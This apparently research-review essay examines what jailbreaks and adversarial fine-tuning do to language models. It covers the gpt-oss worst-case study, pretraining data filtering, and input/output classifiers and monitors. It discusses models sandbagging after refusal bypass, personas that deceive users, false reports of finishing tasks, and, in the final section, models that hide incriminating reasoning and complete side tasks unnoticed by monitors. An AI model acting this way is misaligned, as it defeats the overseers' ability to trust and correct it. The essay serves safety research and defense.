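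The first commenter answered that a model can stop refusing and still perform below its real ability, which the commenter called "spontaneous sandbagging". In the commenter's experience, answers obtained by getting around a refusal were usually weaker than answers from a fine-tuned model. This effect was much smaller for ordinary crimes than for requests that violate deeply held norms, such as plans for mass killing.

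The two then disagreed about which kind of request a typical evaluation resembles. The second commenter hoped that models would treat questions about hacking and biology more like ordinary crime. The first thought that an evaluation about weapons of mass destruction is about mass killing almost by definition, though models would probably hold back less on mild proxy questions. They had no data to share because they had judged the evaluations too sensitive to publish.

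Anthropic reported that its helpful-only model sometimes refused or underperformed, though only on a small fraction of tasks. This fits the objection that models may hold back on the most extreme requests. Measurements of the jailbreak tax can't settle whether they do, because researchers used questions that were harmless or only looked harmful. If models do hold back, a jailbreak removes less of the assistant's caution than the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis implies, and a test that relies on jailbreaking will underestimate what an attacker who can retrain the model could do.

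### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether an attacker can retrain the model depends mainly on how the developer releases it. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so users can change only the prompt unless the developer offers fine-tuning. The developer can also watch for misuse, block answers, close accounts and fix weaknesses. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

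The developers of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo have published many of their base models, so a jailbreak that merely recovered one of these would give an attacker nothing new. Someone with the weights could also go beyond the base model's own behavior by giving it new post-training. For these families, what a jailbreak uncovers therefore matters less than what a determined person could build from the published weights.

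Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure the risks an attacker could create by modifying it. The company argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing an open-weight model should include the changes a malicious party could feasibly make to it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they did this with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

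The researchers made two kinds of altered model. The first is a helpful-only model, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero while preserving scores on general tests. The second was also trained to do as well as possible in either biology, with a web browser, or cybersecurity, with a computer terminal, which is the goal-directed fine-tuning that the commenter had asked for.

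In biology, the additional training raised scores substantially. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model did better than human experts. The retrained model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing.

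In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The retrained model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Supervised fine-tuning and several ways of sampling more attempts added no more than four percentage points.

These results partly resolve the dispute about helpful-only models. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the loss of refusals, so a helpful-only version with good tools would have come fairly close to the worst case they could produce, at least for the model they studied. That model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for an attacker to add. A model with weaker post-training might gain more from further training.

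In 2025, OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. By September 2026, OpenAI was treating the hosted GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and had placed it at the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity. An open-weight model with similar abilities would fail the same test even without retraining.

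The study also found that at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

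The gpt-oss study used test scores as its only measure of risk and notes that it left out the model's tendency to make things up. It therefore thoroughly covers what happens when an assistant stops refusing, but not the other changes that retraining can cause. A habit of making false claims, like the one in Kabir and Tiganj's models, could make a retrained gpt-oss less useful to an attacker, or more dangerous to anyone who trusted it.

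### Matching defenses to the hypotheses

Several of the defenses that researchers have tested make most sense if one particular hypothesis is right.

| Hypothesis | Defense that targets it | Effect of removing dangerous pretraining data | Effect of screening text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Stitching-aware training | Limits what the base model knows | Blocks dangerous answers |
| Assistant minus refusal | Training on recoveries from harmful openings; safety reflection; targeted repair of the refusal direction | Limits what the assistant knows | Blocks dangerous answers |
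| Another persona | Activation capping | Limits the character's knowledge but not its aims | Blocks dangerous answers but may miss deception |
| New traits or damage | Depends on the trait | Limits knowledge but not new habits | May miss false claims and other harmless-looking faults |

A defender who relied on one targeted method would have to know in advance how the next attack would affect the model, and attacks differ in their effects, as PAIR and DAN did in Chua and colleagues' measurements. Some targeted methods, such as activation capping, also work only while they are applied to the running model, so they suit hosted models, where the developer controls how the model runs, better than open-weight ones. Defenses that work under several hypotheses are therefore more attractive, and there are two main candidates.

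### Filtering pretraining data

A model can't reveal facts it never learned, whether it answers as a base model, an assistant or a villain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data and training models from scratch on the rest.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labeled examples classifies the remaining documents by whether they are really about the unwanted subject. The full filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

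O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which came from a mixture with more scientific and instructional text. In the stricter version of the experiment, they skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final mixture. In the milder version, they applied the second stage to the final mixture and removed 5.0% of it.

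The result was measured with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Random guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Questions that other language models could answer from the options alone were therefore dropped. Another version of the test gives the model each option separately and compares the probabilities it assigns to them.

On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss of general knowledge or common sense. They scored lower than an unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking is a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text.

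Filtering had a much clearer advantage when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. These results would be expected if post-training safeguards cover up knowledge that is still in the weights, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

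The durability is relative, since O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, and point out that the harmless WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

None of these models had chat training, so the experiment did not test a jailbroken assistant. The result should still hold for assistants if post-training doesn't restore the knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues found that post-training can add knowledge, so a developer would need to filter the post-training data as well.

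OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss not to refuse, then compared it with o4-mini, which they had trained the same way. O4-mini is an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been halved like this. The two models' biology scores were about the same. A likely explanation is that halving a dataset leaves most facts in at least some documents, and a large model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed nearly everything that mentioned the subject. Their models also differ greatly in size from gpt-oss, and nobody has shown that strict filtering works as well at the scale of the leading models.

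### What filtering can't remove

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included it. A capable assistant with web search might therefore find what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may give an attacker limited extra help in such cases, because the attacker could have searched for the same material. That argument is weaker for a model that can combine many sources and plan the work.

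Circuit breaking helped with this weakness because it made models worse at using dangerous material in the prompt. Together, the two methods gave better protection than either alone on most tests, though no combination held up against everything the researchers tried.

For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied information could even be useful. The developer could train the model without certain knowledge, then give vetted scientists access to that knowledge through a restricted database. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would not get the knowledge, because it would be missing from the weights and they would have no access to the database.

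O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting further protection. It gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess, and that the falsehoods, which were written separately, did not give the models a coherent false belief.

Filtering training data works less well against bad behavior than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found that these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They propose that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise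 knowledge. If they are right, no practical filter would keep a model from playing a villain, because villains appear throughout fiction, history and news, and a model probably needs some of that material to recognize harm.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

The other broad defense is to screen the conversation. A classifier that reads only text does not depend on what has happened inside the model. Dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whether they come from an assistant without refusals or from something more like a base model, and the classifier can block them in either case.

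Anthropic's releases show how much developers now rely on safeguards outside the model's weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines classifiers that evaluate the request and answer together, classifiers that work in two stages, and probes that read the model's activations. Government testing institutes in the UK and US and the research organization FAR.AI tested versions of it. OpenAI also uses two stages for GPT-6 Astra. Fast classifiers check every conversation for sensitive subjects, and a slower reasoning model examines whatever they flag and blocks answers it rates as too risky.

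Some of this screening depends on the model's internals. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a separate check confirms whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

The four hypotheses also matter for classifiers that read a model's activations. If a jailbreak leaves the assistant largely intact, a classifier trained on that assistant should still work. If the jailbreak moves the model a long way toward its base or creates something new, the classifier might fail. For prompt-level jailbreaks, the evidence so far is fairly favorable to these classifiers. In Chua and colleagues' tests, signals of harm appeared during the answer even when an attack had suppressed them beforehand.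 Adding classifiers that read text protects against cases where the activation classifiers fail.

Screening makes jailbreaks harder but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI tests Astra's own resistance to jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off. It reports that the model answers severe biology requests safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the classifiers make jailbreaking considerably harder. But it expects any deep-learning model to have some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

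OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting through, because it thinks a novice trying to cause severe biological harm would need tailored help at many steps. Repeated requests give the developer more chances to notice and close the account. This reasoning applies only to hosted models, because no developer is watching the conversation when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

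Broad screening also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. The company accepted a wide safety margin because the model's abilities had grown.

Classifiers built to find dangerous content are less suited to catching a persona that deceives its user or a model that falsely reports finishing a task, since neither has to write anything that looks dangerous. OpenAI has added a separate monitor for this kind of problem, which compares Astra's actions with the user's request, reads the model's written reasoning, and can pause or end a conversation when it finds a serious mismatch. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss misaligned behavior and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

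Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling their reasoning and completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
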